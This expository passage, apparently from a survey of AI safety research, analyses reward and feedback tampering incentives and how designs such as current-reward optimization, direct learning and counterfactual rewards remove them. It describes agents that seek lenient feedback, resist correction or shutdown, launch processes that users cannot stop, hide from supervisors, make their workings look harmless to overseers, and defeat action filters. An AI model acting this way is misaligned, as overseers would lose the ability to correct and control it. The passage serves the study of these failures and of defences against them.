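Everitt and Hutter make the incentive precise by adding two people, an expert and a fool, to the rocks-and-diamonds grid. The user values each kind of object at +1 or −1, chosen at random, and the agent does not know which. If the agent visits the expert, it receives the correct values as feedback. If it visits the fool, who is happy with anything, it receives +1 for both. The naive reward model adopts whichever values it is given.

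The example becomes easy to calculate if we reduce it to one rock and one diamond, and let the agent consult one person and then move every object whose inferred value is positive. These numbers are a simplification of the paper's grid, in which the agent also has to walk to people and push objects around. The user has four equally likely sets of preferences:

| User's values (diamond, rock) | Ask the expert: observed reward | Ask the expert: true value | Ask the fool: observed reward | Ask the fool: true value |
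| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1, +1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1, +1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| −1, −1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Average | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The standard agent asks the fool because this gives an average observed reward of 2, compared with 1 for asking the expert. The user is worse off, with an average true value of 0 instead of 1. Asking the fool never gives the agent a lower observed reward than asking the expert, so the agent has no use for information about what the user wants.

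When the expert says that an object is unwanted, the agent leaves it alone, and both the observed reward and the true value are 0. When the fool approves the same object, the agent moves it, which adds 1 to the observed reward and subtracts 1 from the true value. If the user likes most things, few objects are unwanted, so the incentive to tamper and the harm are both small.

The paper's Appendix C uses a different simplified example. The user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, and the agent can ask the expert, ask the fool, or try to collect a rock or a diamond. Attempts to collect a rock always succeed, while attempts to collect a diamond succeed one time in four. The fool always says "rock". The agent receives a reward of 1 whenever it collects the item named in the latest feedback, and 0 otherwise. The episode begins with the expert's truthful answer, after which the agent has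 two actions.

Suppose the expert has said "diamond". If the agent tries to collect a diamond twice, its expected reward is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If it asks the fool and then collects a rock, its reward is 0 + 1 = 1. So it asks the fool, and the user, who wanted diamonds, gets nothing of value.

Both calculations favour the fool by a factor of two, but for different reasons. In the two-object version, the fool makes more objects count as valuable. In the appendix, the number of valuable items stays the same, but the fool replaces one that is hard to get with one that is easy. The agent in the two-object version does not know what the user wants when it chooses the fool, whereas in the appendix the expert has already told it. More information about the user's wishes would not make this agent behave better, because knowing Θ* does not change the reward its implemented reward function will give.

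The appendix gives totals only for a user who wants diamonds. If the user wants rocks, the agent can collect one with each action for a total of 2, and has no reason to consult the fool. Before the expert speaks, the standard agent's expected reward is therefore (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, but the expected true value to the user is only (2 + 0)/2 = 1. For an agent that always followed the expert, expected reward and true value would both be (2 + 0.5)/2 = 1.25.

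The gain from tampering also grows with the length of the episode. With ten actions left after the expert has said "diamond", the honest policy has an expected reward of 2.5. An agent that asks the fool first uses one action to do so and then collects nine rocks, for a reward of 9. With only one action left, the honest policy has an expected reward of 0.25 and asking the fool gives 0, so the agent tries for a diamond.

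### Why the agent only "may" have the incentive

Everitt and Hutter claim only that standard reward modelling agents *may* have a feedback tampering incentive. They name one exception, a reward model that ignores user feedback. The agent then cannot affect its reward by changing the feedback. This is a poor design because the reward function would never learn anything, but it fits the same diagram.

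The expert-and-fool example contains less artificial exceptions. Suppose the fool approves each object at random with probability p, regardless of what the user wants. The agent's expected observed reward is then 2p from asking the fool and 1 from asking the expert, so it prefers the fool at p = 0.8 and the expert at p = 0.3. The arrows are the same in both cases, and in both the fool's answers carry no information about what the user wants. The last action in the appendix version is another exception. The path A_2 → S_3 → D_3 → Θ_3 → R_3 exists, but the agent cannot benefit from it, because asking for feedback takes up the step in which it could have earned a reward.

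It is also not enough that the reward depends on the feedback. Suppose the fool tosses a coin and approves either both objects or neither. The agent's observed reward is then 2 or 0, depending entirely on the fool's feedback, but the average is 1, the same as with the expert. An agent that maximizes expected reward has no reason to prefer the fool. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) deals with the same difficulty in its proofs about which variables an agent would gain from observing. Showing that two variables can depend on each other was not sufficient, so the proof had to construct a case in which the *expected* utility changes.

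The criterion that Everitt and colleagues later proved for single-decision diagrams has the same limit, since a directed path guarantees only that the incentive exists in at least one model that fits the diagram. Whether a particular learner has the incentive depends on numbers that the diagram leaves out, such as how easily it can reach a lenient rater, how lenient that rater is and how many steps remain to benefit.

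A designer usually does not know these numbers in advance, and they can change as the agent becomes more capable. A robot that cannot yet phrase a persuasive question gains nothing from trying, but it may gain a lot after further training, even though the diagram stays the same. Everitt and Hutter therefore look for changes to the agent's objective that remove the unwanted path, either by holding fixed the reward function that scores each plan or by basing the reward on something the agent's actions cannot affect.

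## August 2019: Judging plans by the current reward function

When a standard agent plans at step t, it values a predicted state S_k at R(S_k; Θ_k). Everitt and colleagues propose using R(S_k; Θ_t) instead, a design they call current-reward-function optimization, which builds on Schmidhuber's rule for the Gödel machine. The agent would score higher if Θ_t were more lenient, but Θ_t is fixed before the agent chooses A_t, so no remaining action can change it. A plan that makes the reward function more lenient later gets no credit for doing so.

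### Query access and simulated futures

To score an imagined state with Θ_t, the agent must be able to compute the reward of a state it has not visited, an ability Everitt and colleagues call query access to the reward function. An ordinary reinforcement learner lacks this access because it receives only the reward for its current state. Since the reward function is usually a computer program, a developer can often let the agent's planner run it.

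In a diagram where the reward function is fixed but unknown, giving the agent query access to it adds information links from Θ to every action. If the reward function can change, the agent also has to know which part of its environment holds the reward parameters. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, the developer gives the agent the reward formula and tells it which two tiles hold the parameters.

The program must also accept the kind of state that the agent predicts. A planner that predicts only the positions of objects cannot use a reward function that reads camera images. Everitt and colleagues suggest training the reward function on the agent's internal representation, or defining it on observations that the agent can predict. Query access may also speed up learning, because the agent then only has to learn how the world responds to its actions.

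With a transition model T and an episode that ends at step m, the agent does the following at step t:

```
read the current state S_t and the current reward function Θ_t
for each possible policy π:
    simulate the states S_{t+1}, ..., S_m that follow from π under T
    score(π) = R(S_t; Θ_t) + R(S_{t+1}; Θ_t) + ... + R(S_m; Θ_t)
take the action that the highest-scoring policy chooses in S_t
at step t+1, read Θ_{t+1} and start again
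```

If the agent learns from feedback, it first runs the reward model to obtain Θ_t. The standard agent's algorithm differs only in the score.

Suppose the agent can push one diamond and three rocks into the goal area, and only the final state counts. The reward parameters start at +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The standard agent gives a score of 4 to the plan of flipping the rock parameter and bringing in everything. An agent that uses the current reward function scores it at 1 − 3 = −2, and scores bringing in only the diamond at 1. This agent could still flip the parameter, but doing so would not raise its score.

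Everitt, Kumar and Hutter tested this in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, using a grid modelled on the puzzle game Baba Is You, in which players change the rules by pushing words around. The position of the reward word initially makes diamonds the rewarded object, but there are more rocks, so an agent gets the most reward by first pushing the word to make rocks rewarded and then collecting them. The standard agent quickly learned to do this. The agent that used the current reward function left the word alone. It received less reward but did much better at the intended task of collecting diamonds.

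The agent in this experiment learned one value function for the number of rocks in the goal area and another for the number of diamonds, and acted on whichever one the current word selected. It did not simulate futures, so the design principle does not strictly require a planner. But the experiment relied on the designers splitting the objective into two quantities they knew in advance, and a reward function trained on human judgements has no such split. Everitt and colleagues expected the change to be relatively easy for most model-based learners and harder for model-free ones, which learn values directly without predicting future states.

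### Why a learned reward predictor does not give the same protection

Many model-based learners choose actions by simulating the future, which can look similar to current-reward-function optimization. The difference is that these learners usually get their simulated rewards from a predictor trained on observed rewards, and the predictor learns whatever raises those rewards, including tampering.

Suppose the agent walks over the rock tile by accident a couple of times and then gets +1 instead of −1 for a rock in the goal area. A good predictor will learn that the reward for rocks depends on the tile. The planner will find a plan that flips the tile and brings in all the rocks, and the predictor will correctly forecast a high reward for it. The current reward function would score every rock in the same simulation at −1, whatever happened to the tile.

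With online reward modelling, the reward model and the reward predictor are both learned, so they are easy to confuse. The reward model turns feedback into Θ_t, and a planner can use its current output without creating this incentive. The reward predictor learns how much reward tends to arrive in different circumstances, which may include the agent having just talked to the fool. A more accurate predictor makes the problem worse because it predicts the gain from tampering more accurately.

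### An agent whose objective changes

Current-reward-function optimization can make an agent's behaviour time-inconsistent as a side effect. The agent chooses each action to serve the reward function of that step, so later actions may undo the work of earlier ones. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, the reward parameters at first give reward for both rocks and diamonds, then change to give reward only for diamonds. The agent pushes rocks into the goal area until the change, and afterwards pushes them out again to make room for diamonds.

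Making the agent optimize its initial reward function forever would not solve the problem, because the agent would have to remember that function and its memory could also change. An agent that acts on its current memory of the initial function raises the same questions.

Everitt and colleagues analyse time-inconsistency by treating the agent at each step as a separate agent with its own rewards. R^1_3 is the value of state S_3 according to Θ_1, and R^2_3 is its value according to Θ_2. Action A_1 maximizes the sum of the rewards with superscript 1, and A_2 the sum of those with superscript 2.

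When the agent chooses A_1, it can respond to this situation in two ways. A time-inconsistency-ignoring agent plans as if all its later actions will still serve Θ_1. The pseudocode above describes this agent, since it simulates each policy through to the end of the episode. A time-inconsistency-considering agent predicts what its later selves will actually do. (These are the ignorant and realistic agents of the 2016 model.) It has to work backwards from the end of the episode:

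```
for k from the last decision step back to t:
    for each possible state S_k and reward function Θ_k:
        for each possible action:
            simulate the rest of the episode, taking each later action
                from the choices already stored for later steps
            add up the rewards of the simulated states according to Θ_k
        store the action with the highest total
take the action stored for the actual S_t and Θ_t
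```

In an invented example, a diamond in the goal area is worth 1 point per step. The shortest route delivers the diamond with five steps left, but crosses a tile that flips the diamond parameter to −1. A detour avoids the tile and delivers the diamond with four steps left. The ignoring agent scores the short route at 5 and the detour at 4, so it takes the short route. After the flip, delivering the diamond would lose points, so the agent keeps it out of the goal area. The considering agent predicts this, scores the short route at 0, and takes the detour.

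In the diagram, the considering agent's reason to protect its reward function is the path

A_1 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R^1_3.

The agent's first action can change the next reward function, Θ_2, which determines its second action and so affects the final state. At step 1, the agent evaluates that state using Θ_1, so it has an incentive to control Θ_2 even though it doesn't use Θ_2 to score any rewards. Omohundro predicted this kind of goal preservation.

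This path seems to conflict with the rule that if every path from a variable to an agent's utility passes through the agent's own later actions, the agent can gain only by making that variable more informative. The rule assumes that the later actions serve the same objective as the earlier ones. Here A_2 is chosen to serve Θ_2, so from the point of view of step 1 it is a different agent's action, and the agent at step 1 can gain by influencing what that other agent wants.

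The ignoring agent needs two diagrams, one of reality and one of the model it plans with. The diagram of reality is the same as the considering agent's and contains the path. In the planning model, A_2 maximizes the rewards marked 1. Knowing Θ_2 does not help with that, so the information link from Θ_2 to A_2 drops out, as did the link from the calorie recommender's walking-distance estimate. No path then leads from Θ_2 to any reward marked 1, so the agent has no incentive to change or preserve Θ_2. The argument also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's choices, one of the assumptions listed in the 2021 revision.

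### Why a learner should not protect its reward function

A considering agent is useful when the reward function is finished and correct, because it protects the function from accidents and intruders. But like the realistic agent of 2016, it will also resist the developer's corrections unless it can tell which changes come from the developer. This resistance becomes the main problem when the reward function is learned from feedback.

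The relevant path now runs through the feedback data:

A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → Θ_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R^1_3.

The agent can influence the feedback, the feedback changes what its later self will do, and this affects the states that Θ_1 scores. Everitt and colleagues conclude that a considering agent may have a feedback tampering incentive. Unlike the standard agent, which looks for lenient feedback, this agent tries to prevent any feedback that would change its behaviour.

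The example with one rock and one diamond illustrates this numerically. Suppose the agent initially estimates that a rock is worth +1 and a diamond −1. It can ask the expert, ask the fool or ask nobody, and asking takes no time. It then moves every object whose latest estimated value is positive. As before, the user's four possible sets of preferences are equally likely.

| Choice | Objects the agent then moves | Standard agent's score | Considering agent's score | Ignoring agent's score | Average true value |
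| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ask nobody | The rock | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ask the expert | Those the user wants | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask the fool | Both | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The considering agent scores everything by its starting estimate. If it asks nobody, it will move the rock, which is worth 1. If it asks the fool, it will move both objects, which is worth 1 − 1 = 0. If it asks the expert, it is equally likely to move both objects, only the diamond, only the rock, or nothing. Under the starting estimate, these outcomes are worth 0, −1, 1 and 0, which average 0. Asking nobody scores highest, so the agent avoids both the expert and the fool.

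Changing the numbers would not make the agent seek advice. Without new feedback, it already acts optimally according to its starting estimate, so feedback that only changes its later choices cannot raise its score under that estimate. Such an agent therefore never has an incentive to learn that its estimate is wrong.

Everitt and colleagues describe a variant in which the expert and the fool chase the agent to give it feedback. The considering agent protects its current estimate of what the user wants, whether or not that estimate is correct, so at first it runs away from both. If the fool catches it, it believes that both objects are valuable. In the two-object version, it then scores being left alone or being caught by the fool again at 2, and being caught by the expert at 1, so it runs only from the expert. If the expert catches it first and reports that the user wants only diamonds, it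 runs only from the fool.

The ignoring agent plans as if it will move only the rock, whoever it talks to, so it scores all three choices at 1. It has no reason to seek out the fool or avoid the expert, and whose feedback it gets depends on chance. If each choice is equally likely, the average true value is 1/3, all of it from the cases where the agent meets the expert. In the paper's grid, a randomly moving agent is much more likely to run into the expert than the fool, so it usually ends up with the correct objective. Removing the incentive to tamper does not improve the feedback the agent gets, and Everitt and colleagues add that developers of real systems must make correct feedback much more likely than incorrect feedback.

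Because of its indifference, the ignoring agent learns from feedback it receives but will not give up any reward to get more, which matters when asking takes time. In the appendix version of the paper's example, asking uses up one of the agent's two actions, and a diamond is four times as hard to get as a rock. After the expert has said "diamond", the agent values two attempts at a diamond at 0.5. It values asking the fool and then collecting a rock at 0, since it still scores by the expert's answer. The designer wants this result, but suppose the fool had spoken first and said "rock". By the same reasoning, the agent would value collecting two rocks at 2, and asking the expert and then collecting a rock at 1, so it would not ask the expert even if the user wanted diamonds.

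### What the ignoring agent leaves unprotected

Everitt and colleagues judge how corrigible each agent is by whether it tolerates corrections, maintains the user's ability to make them, and avoids starting things that the user could not later correct. They adapt these properties from a definition by Soares and colleagues (2015), but leave out its condition that the agent should not manipulate or deceive its users, because they treat deceit as a form of reward tampering.

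The ignoring agent tolerates corrections, but the other two properties do not follow from its objective. It has no reason to repair a broken feedback button, or to choose a slower way of completing a task when the quickest way would cut the button's cable.

The paper's diamond-making case, which concerns the third property, has an agent whose reward depends directly on the number of diamonds produced. The agent can launch a diamond-making process that is very hard to stop. It understands its user well enough to predict that they want only a million diamonds and that any more will make them worse off. It also predicts that the user will try to change its reward function after the first million.

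The ignoring agent will not resist this change, but the change may come too late, since the process keeps running regardless of the agent's reward function. Suppose a process that the user can stop would make one million diamonds, and an unstoppable one would make ten million. The current reward function scores the second plan ten times as high, so the agent picks it. Understanding what the user really wants does not change the agent's choice, because only Θ_t enters the score. A considering agent would have an extra reason to launch the unstoppable process, since it foresees that its later self will stop making diamonds.

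One response is to put the missing properties into the reward function. If walking over the parameter tiles brought a negative reward, the ignoring agent would avoid them. Everitt and colleagues consider it an open question whether anyone can specify such penalties reliably in more complex environments. For agents that learn from feedback, they require that training the reward model take priority over improving the agent. At every stage, the reward model must be accurate enough to give a low score to any plan that would take control away from the user. They say recursive reward modelling, in which agents trained earlier help the user evaluate the next one, may help.

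This requirement is demanding because online training is meant to correct errors in the reward function later. The ignoring agent is safe to correct only if the reward function already gives the right reward to plans that would prevent correction.

Developers can also combine the two responses by designing an agent that considers changes to one component and ignores changes to another. For example, it could foresee the effects of damage to its beliefs about the world, and so protect them, while ignoring future changes to its reward function, which leaves the user free to make them.

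### Which learning algorithms ignore changes

A developer may get either kind of agent without choosing it, because the learning algorithm can determine how the agent treats interference. Evidence for this comes from a simpler case, in which a person overrides the agent's actions but leaves the reward function alone. Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a robot that can either sort boxes inside a warehouse or go outside to carry boxes in. Carrying boxes in earns a higher reward because it is more important, but it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside. If the robot learns from these interruptions, it may come to prefer staying inside, although nobody intended this.

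Orseau and Armstrong therefore treat an interruption as a temporary replacement of the agent's policy, not as an event in its environment. Roughly, an agent is safely interruptible if it learns to act as if nobody will ever interrupt it again, despite repeated interruptions during training.

An agent that plans for interruptions can fail this test, as a small example shows. In state 1, the agent can stay for a reward of 0.9 or move to state 2 for a reward of 1. In state 2 it can again earn 1, but an interruption there forces it to take an action worth 0. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, the best policy is worth 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2, and staying in state 1 forever is worth 1.8. If interruptions happen at least half the time, moving to state 2 is worth at most 1.75. An agent that plans for them therefore stays in state 1, where nobody can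 interrupt it.

Whether a learner takes them into account depends on a detail of its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard algorithms that estimate the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in state s. After an action brings reward r and leads to state s′, they move the estimate towards these targets:

- Q-learning: r + γ max Q(s′, a′), using the best action available in s′.
- Sarsa: r + γ Q(s′, a′), using the action a′ that the agent actually takes next.

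If a person forces the agent to take a bad action in s′, Sarsa's target falls and Q-learning's stays the same. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. The proof covers behaviour in the limit, in a finite environment where the agent can always get from any state to any other, and requires the chance of interruption to rise slowly enough for the agent to keep exploring. Sarsa is not safely interruptible, but a simple modification makes it so.

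Q-learning is off-policy, which means it can learn the value of one policy while following another. Sarsa is on-policy, which means it learns the value of the policy it follows. Everitt and colleagues suggested in 2019 that on-policy algorithms may naturally consider time-inconsistency and off-policy ones may naturally ignore it. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021), Langlois and Everitt showed that this division does not predict an algorithm's behaviour.

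They extend the Markov decision process with a function that gives the probability of each action being executed, given the state and the agent's policy. This can represent a supervisor's override, a safety constraint, a damaged motor or errors introduced when a developer compresses the policy. Learning objectives that are equivalent in an ordinary decision process then lead to different behaviour:

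| Learning method | What it learns when something modifies its actions |
| --- | --- |
| Evolution strategies and other direct searches for the highest total reward | The best policy given the modifications, including ways to avoid them |
| Q-learning | The best policy for a world without modifications |
| Sarsa, with the next action drawn from the agent's own policy ("virtual") | The best policy for a world without modifications |
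| Sarsa, with the next action as actually executed ("empirical") | Values that include future modifications, so it may steer away from states where they occur |

Virtual Sarsa ignores modifications to its actions, as Q-learning does, even though it is on-policy. Whether a learner ignores them depends on whether it estimates future value using the actions it would choose or the actions that are carried out. Empirical Sarsa can fail to converge, because in some environments no policy satisfies its equations.

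Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a learner can avoid modifications. It can move to states where they are less restrictive, for instance by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. It can also adapt its policy to avoid triggering them, for instance by making its internal workings look harmless to an overseer who inspects them. Direct reward maximization can lead to both. Their experiments agreed with the theory. They also cite earlier work by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated a filter on its actions.

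Ignoring modifications has the same drawback here as in the rocks-and-diamonds grid. A robot trained with Q-learning does not learn to circumvent its supervisor, but it also does not learn to avoid an area where it will damage its motors, because it estimates values as if the motors will keep working.

These results do not make Q-learning safe against reward tampering. An ordinary Q-learner ignores changes to its actions, but it still learns from whatever reward it receives. If stepping on a tile changes the reward for rocks to +1, the agent's value estimate for stepping on the tile will rise. To get a time-inconsistency-ignoring agent from Q-learning, the developer has to recompute the reward of each recorded step with the current Θ_t, then use the best next action according to the resulting values. The gridworld agent with separate value functions for rocks and diamonds did something similar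 for an objective with only two parts.

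## August 2019: Objectives that the agent's actions cannot move

An agent that scores its plans by the current reward function either resists feedback or is indifferent to it, and either way it will not give anything up to find out whether its objective is wrong. The remaining two designs in the August 2019 paper give the agent a reason to seek feedback by making its reward depend on something it can learn about but cannot change. In direct learning, this is the intended reward function Θ*. In the counterfactual design, it is the reward function that people's feedback would have produced if the agent had followed a fixed, harmless policy.

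### Direct learning

A direct learner assigns each predicted state S_k the reward R(S_k; Θ*). Everitt and colleagues called this approach uninfluenceable reward modelling in 2019 and direct learning in the 2021 revision. The agent cannot calculate this reward because Θ* is unknown, so it assigns probabilities to the possible values of Θ*. Its prior, P(Θ*), gives the probability of each candidate reward function before any feedback. Its likelihood, P(D_t | Θ*, S_t), gives the probability that a user with particular wishes would give particular feedback in a particular situation. Bayes' rule combines the two into a posterior, the agent's updated belief about Θ*.

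In the causal influence diagram, arrows now run from Θ* directly to the rewards, and no arrow runs from the feedback data to any reward. This removes the tampering path of the standard agent, A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → Θ_2 → R_2. The path that remains is

A_1 → S_2 → D_2 → A_2 → S_3 → R_3.

The path from the feedback to the reward passes through the agent's own later action, so the agent can gain from influencing the feedback only by making it more informative about Θ*. This rule holds here because both actions serve Θ*. The same rule failed for the agent that considers time-inconsistency, because its later actions served a different reward function.

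*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) had already described a problem of this kind. It defines a game in which a person and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the person observes the parameters of the reward function. The robot has to learn them from what the person does, so the person's actions are the feedback data. The parameters are static, so in this game the robot cannot change what the person wants.

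The direct learner chooses its actions as follows:

```
for each possible policy π:
    simulate the remaining states and feedback of the episode under π
    use Bayes' rule to update the belief about Θ* on the whole simulated history
    score each simulated state by its expected reward under that updated belief
take the action that the highest-scoring policy chooses
```

The agent has to update its beliefs about Θ* within each simulated future. Everitt and colleagues warn that scoring every simulated future with a best guess at Θ* from the data so far would produce a time-inconsistency-ignoring agent, which sees no value in feedback it has not yet received.

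The appendix version of the expert-and-fool example, in which a diamond turns up only one time in four, shows the difference. Suppose the fool has spoken first and said "rock", and the agent has n actions left. The ignoring agent collects rocks for the whole episode. A direct learner that knows the fool is uninformative still thinks the user is equally likely to want rocks or diamonds, so it values n rocks at 0.5n. If it uses one action to ask the expert, it then earns 1 per action if the user wants rocks and 0.25 if the user wants diamonds, for an expected total of 0.625(n − 1). Asking is better when n is more than 5. With ten actions left, asking is worth 5.625 and collecting rocks is worth 5, so the agent goes to the expert. With two actions left, it collects rocks.

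A direct learner also handles the diamond-making case, where the ignoring agent fails. If the direct learner predicts that the user wants only a million diamonds, it scores the unstoppable process that makes ten million below the one the user can stop, because it scores them with Θ* and not with the currently installed reward function. It also has a reason to repair a broken feedback button, since the button gives it information.

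### Why the agent cannot expect to shift its own beliefs

Let h be a complete history of states, actions and feedback, and θ a possible value of Θ*. Bayes' rule gives the posterior after h:

P(θ | h) = P(θ) P(h | θ, π) / P(h | π).

The policy π does not affect this value, because the probabilities with which π picks its actions appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. To find the belief that the agent expects to end up with, we average the posterior over all histories, each weighted by its probability under π:

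Σ_h P(h | π) P(θ | h) = Σ_h P(θ) P(h | θ, π) = P(θ).

The last step holds because the probabilities of all histories, given θ, add up to 1. The expected posterior therefore equals the prior under every policy. The derivation uses only Bayes' rule and the assumption that P(θ) is the same whatever the agent does. The diagram represents this assumption by having no arrow into Θ*.

Suppose the agent believes there is a 50 percent chance that the user wants rocks. If it asks the expert, its belief will go to 100 percent or 0, with equal probability. If it asks someone who is right 80 percent of the time, the belief will go to 80 or 20 percent. If it asks someone it knows to be a fool, the belief will stay at 50. The average is 50 percent in all three cases. For the standard agent with a naive reward model, asking the fool moves the estimate to "rocks" with certainty.

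So a direct learner cannot make a fixed outcome, such as one rock in the goal area, look more valuable on average by choosing whom to ask. Feedback helps it only by letting it choose different actions depending on the answer. If asking carries no penalty, it never lowers the learner's expected score, because the learner can always ignore the answer.

The equation constrains only the average of the agent's beliefs. A policy can still affect how far beliefs spread around that average, and an agent that wants information will try to increase that spread. The equation also does not cover side effects on the person being asked. Most importantly, its probabilities are the agent's own. If they are wrong, the agent's beliefs can move predictably in one direction, and an outside observer could foresee this although the agent could not.

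### When the likelihood is wrong

The two-object version of the example, with a truthful expert and a fool who approves everything, shows how much depends on the likelihood. After asking, the agent moves each object it now expects to be worth more than 0.

| What the agent's likelihood assumes | Score for asking the expert | Score for asking the fool | Average true value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
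| Expert truthful, fool uninformative (correct) | 1 | 0 | 1, since it asks the expert |
| Both truthful | 1 | 1 | 1 if it asks the expert, 0 if it asks the fool |
| Fool truthful, expert uninformative | 0 | 1 | 0, since it asks the fool |
| Both uninformative | 0 | 0 | 0, since no answer changes what it does |

With the correct likelihood, the agent asks the expert and gives the user the best possible result. If it trusts both sources equally, it has no preference between them, so any small difference determines which one it asks. If the expert is slightly further away, the agent asks the fool, who says the user wants both objects. The agent then moves both and believes it has earned a reward of 2, when the true average is 0.

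The user in this last case is as badly off as with the standard agent, but for a different reason. The standard agent scores the fool at 2 in advance because it foresees the lenient answer. The trusting direct learner scores the fool at 1 because it expects a truthful answer. If it foresaw that the fool would approve everything regardless of the user's preferences, then by Bayes' rule the answer would not change its beliefs about them. A direct learner can therefore mistakenly trust a lenient source, but it has no incentive to look for one.

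Everitt and colleagues point out that, within the model, the agent cannot learn from experience whom to trust, because it never observes Θ* or the rewards that depend on it. Any stream of approvals from the fool is equally consistent with a truthful fool whose user likes everything and with an uninformative fool. If the expert and the fool contradict each other, the agent learns that at least one of them is wrong, but not which. More generally, a source that always reports the user's values and a source that always reports their opposite produce the same data if we also reverse the user's values. The mirror worlds in the 2017 work on corrupt rewards present the same difficulty. More data does not help, so the designer has to supply the likelihood.

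Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested deriving it from the assumption that people act approximately rationally, so that the probability of a choice grows exponentially with its value to the person. This is reasonable when nobody has interfered with the person, but it does not describe feedback that the agent has corrupted, as when the robot promises its user a luxurious afterlife for choosing rocks. Suppose the object the user wants is worth 2 to them and the other is worth 0. The model then predicts that a user who wants rocks will say so with probability e² / (e² + 1), or 88 percent, and the answer "rocks" raises the robot's belief that the user wants rocks from 50 to 88 percent. If the promise would have made any user say "rocks", the belief should have stayed at 50 percent.

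Even accurate assumptions about a rational person can leave the agent uncertain. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) considers a robot that infers a person's goal by assuming that their action is optimal for that goal. Suppose the true goal has one optimal action and a rival goal has two, including that one. A perfectly rational person with the true goal always takes the shared action, while one with the rival goal takes it half the time if they choose between the two at random. If the robot starts with equal odds and sees the shared action, its belief in the true goal rises to 1 / (1 + 0.5), or two thirds. One observation cannot raise it further, however rational the person is. The paper calls this an inference ceiling and discusses it together with incorrigibility, the failure to accept correction. A person who knows that the robot is watching can avoid such ceilings by choosing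 actions that distinguish the goals. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that people in optimal solutions of the cooperative game teach in this way, and that the robot interprets their actions as teaching. But the robot then needs a likelihood that describes teaching correctly.

### Carey's counterexample

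*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017), a paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), examined how such errors affect an agent's willingness to be switched off. A value learner has a reason to obey a shutdown instruction as long as it can learn something from the instruction about which actions lead to valuable outcomes. Carey constructed scenarios in which a programmer's error in the parameterized reward function removes that reason.

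In an invented example, a robot that tidies rooms is uncertain whether a tidy room is worth 1 or 3 to its user. Being switched off is worth 0. The user sees that the robot is about to roll over a sleeping cat and orders it to shut down. Neither of the robot's candidate reward functions includes cats. Carrying on is worth at least 1 under both, so no belief the robot can form will make shutting down the better choice. If the robot models the user as fallible, it will attribute the order to a mistake. If it models the user as perfectly rational, the order had probability 0 under both candidates, and Bayes' rule does not define a posterior.

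The robot is uncertain about its objective, as the design requires, but its uncertainty does not cover the possibility that matters. The research agenda *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise concludes from Carey's result that incorrigibility may still arise when the system's uncertainty about its reward function is not appropriately specified.

A direct learner should ignore an update that really is wrong, for instance because the fool sent it. But an agent with a wrong likelihood will ignore good corrections in the same way, and the user cannot overrule it. Carey argues for systems that follow shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module instead of the entire prior and reward function. He also discusses difficulties with simple ways of getting such guarantees from a value learner.

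### The reward function that would have been

The counterfactual design does not need a likelihood that specifies what feedback means. The designer chooses a safe policy, π_safe, such as "go to the user and stay there". The agent does not have to follow π_safe, but it scores the states it expects to reach using the reward function that the reward model would have produced if the agent had followed π_safe from the start. The reward is R(S_k; Θ̃_k), where the tilde marks a quantity from that hypothetical episode.

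Everitt and colleagues represent this with a twin diagram that has two copies of most nodes. In the actual copy, the agent's actions lead to states and the states lead to feedback. In the counterfactual copy, π_safe chooses the actions, which lead to hypothetical states and feedback. The two copies share the initial state and Θ*. Each reward evaluates the actual state using the reward function from the counterfactual copy. No arrow leads from an actual action into the counterfactual copy, so the agent can't change Θ̃_k. Actual feedback is still useful to the agent, because Θ* influences both the feedback the user gives and the feedback the user would have given. As in direct learning, every path from the actual feedback to a reward passes through the agent's later actions.

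```
for each possible policy π:
    simulate the rest of the episode under π, including the feedback
    infer which values of Θ* fit the whole history
    simulate the episode from the beginning under π_safe with such a value of Θ*,
        and compute the reward functions that the resulting feedback would produce
    score the states of the first simulation with the reward functions of the second
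take the action that the highest-scoring policy chooses
```

Since both simulations involve chance, the agent averages the score over many runs.

Θ* still appears in this algorithm, but only as a hidden cause that helps the agent predict feedback. The agent observes feedback, unlike the user's true wishes, so it can learn from experience how people respond in different situations. The ambiguity that blocks direct learning does not matter here, because the agent only needs to predict the feedback it would receive under π_safe, and a truthful user who likes rocks would give the same feedback as a contrary user who hates them. This works only if the way people produce feedback is stable and is the same in the actual and the hypothetical episode.

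The reward model can remain naive, so the quality of the objective now depends on the safe policy. In the two-object example:

- If π_safe visits the expert, the counterfactual reward function equals Θ*. The agent scores asking the expert at 1 and asking the fool at 0, and delivers a true value of 1.
- If π_safe visits the fool, the counterfactual reward function approves both objects. The agent moves both without asking anyone, scores this at 2, and delivers an average true value of 0.
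- If π_safe meets nobody, there is no counterfactual feedback. With a reward model that starts at 0 for both objects, every plan scores 0 and the agent has no reason to do anything in particular.

A safe policy that wanders at random would meet the expert with some probability p and the fool otherwise. Suppose the agent has learned from the expert that the user does not want the rock. Its expected counterfactual value for the rock is −p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p, so it moves the rock if p is below one half and leaves it alone if p is above one half. The average true value to the user jumps from 0 to 1 as p rises past one half. The design therefore works with a mediocre safe policy but can fail completely if that policy is slightly worse.

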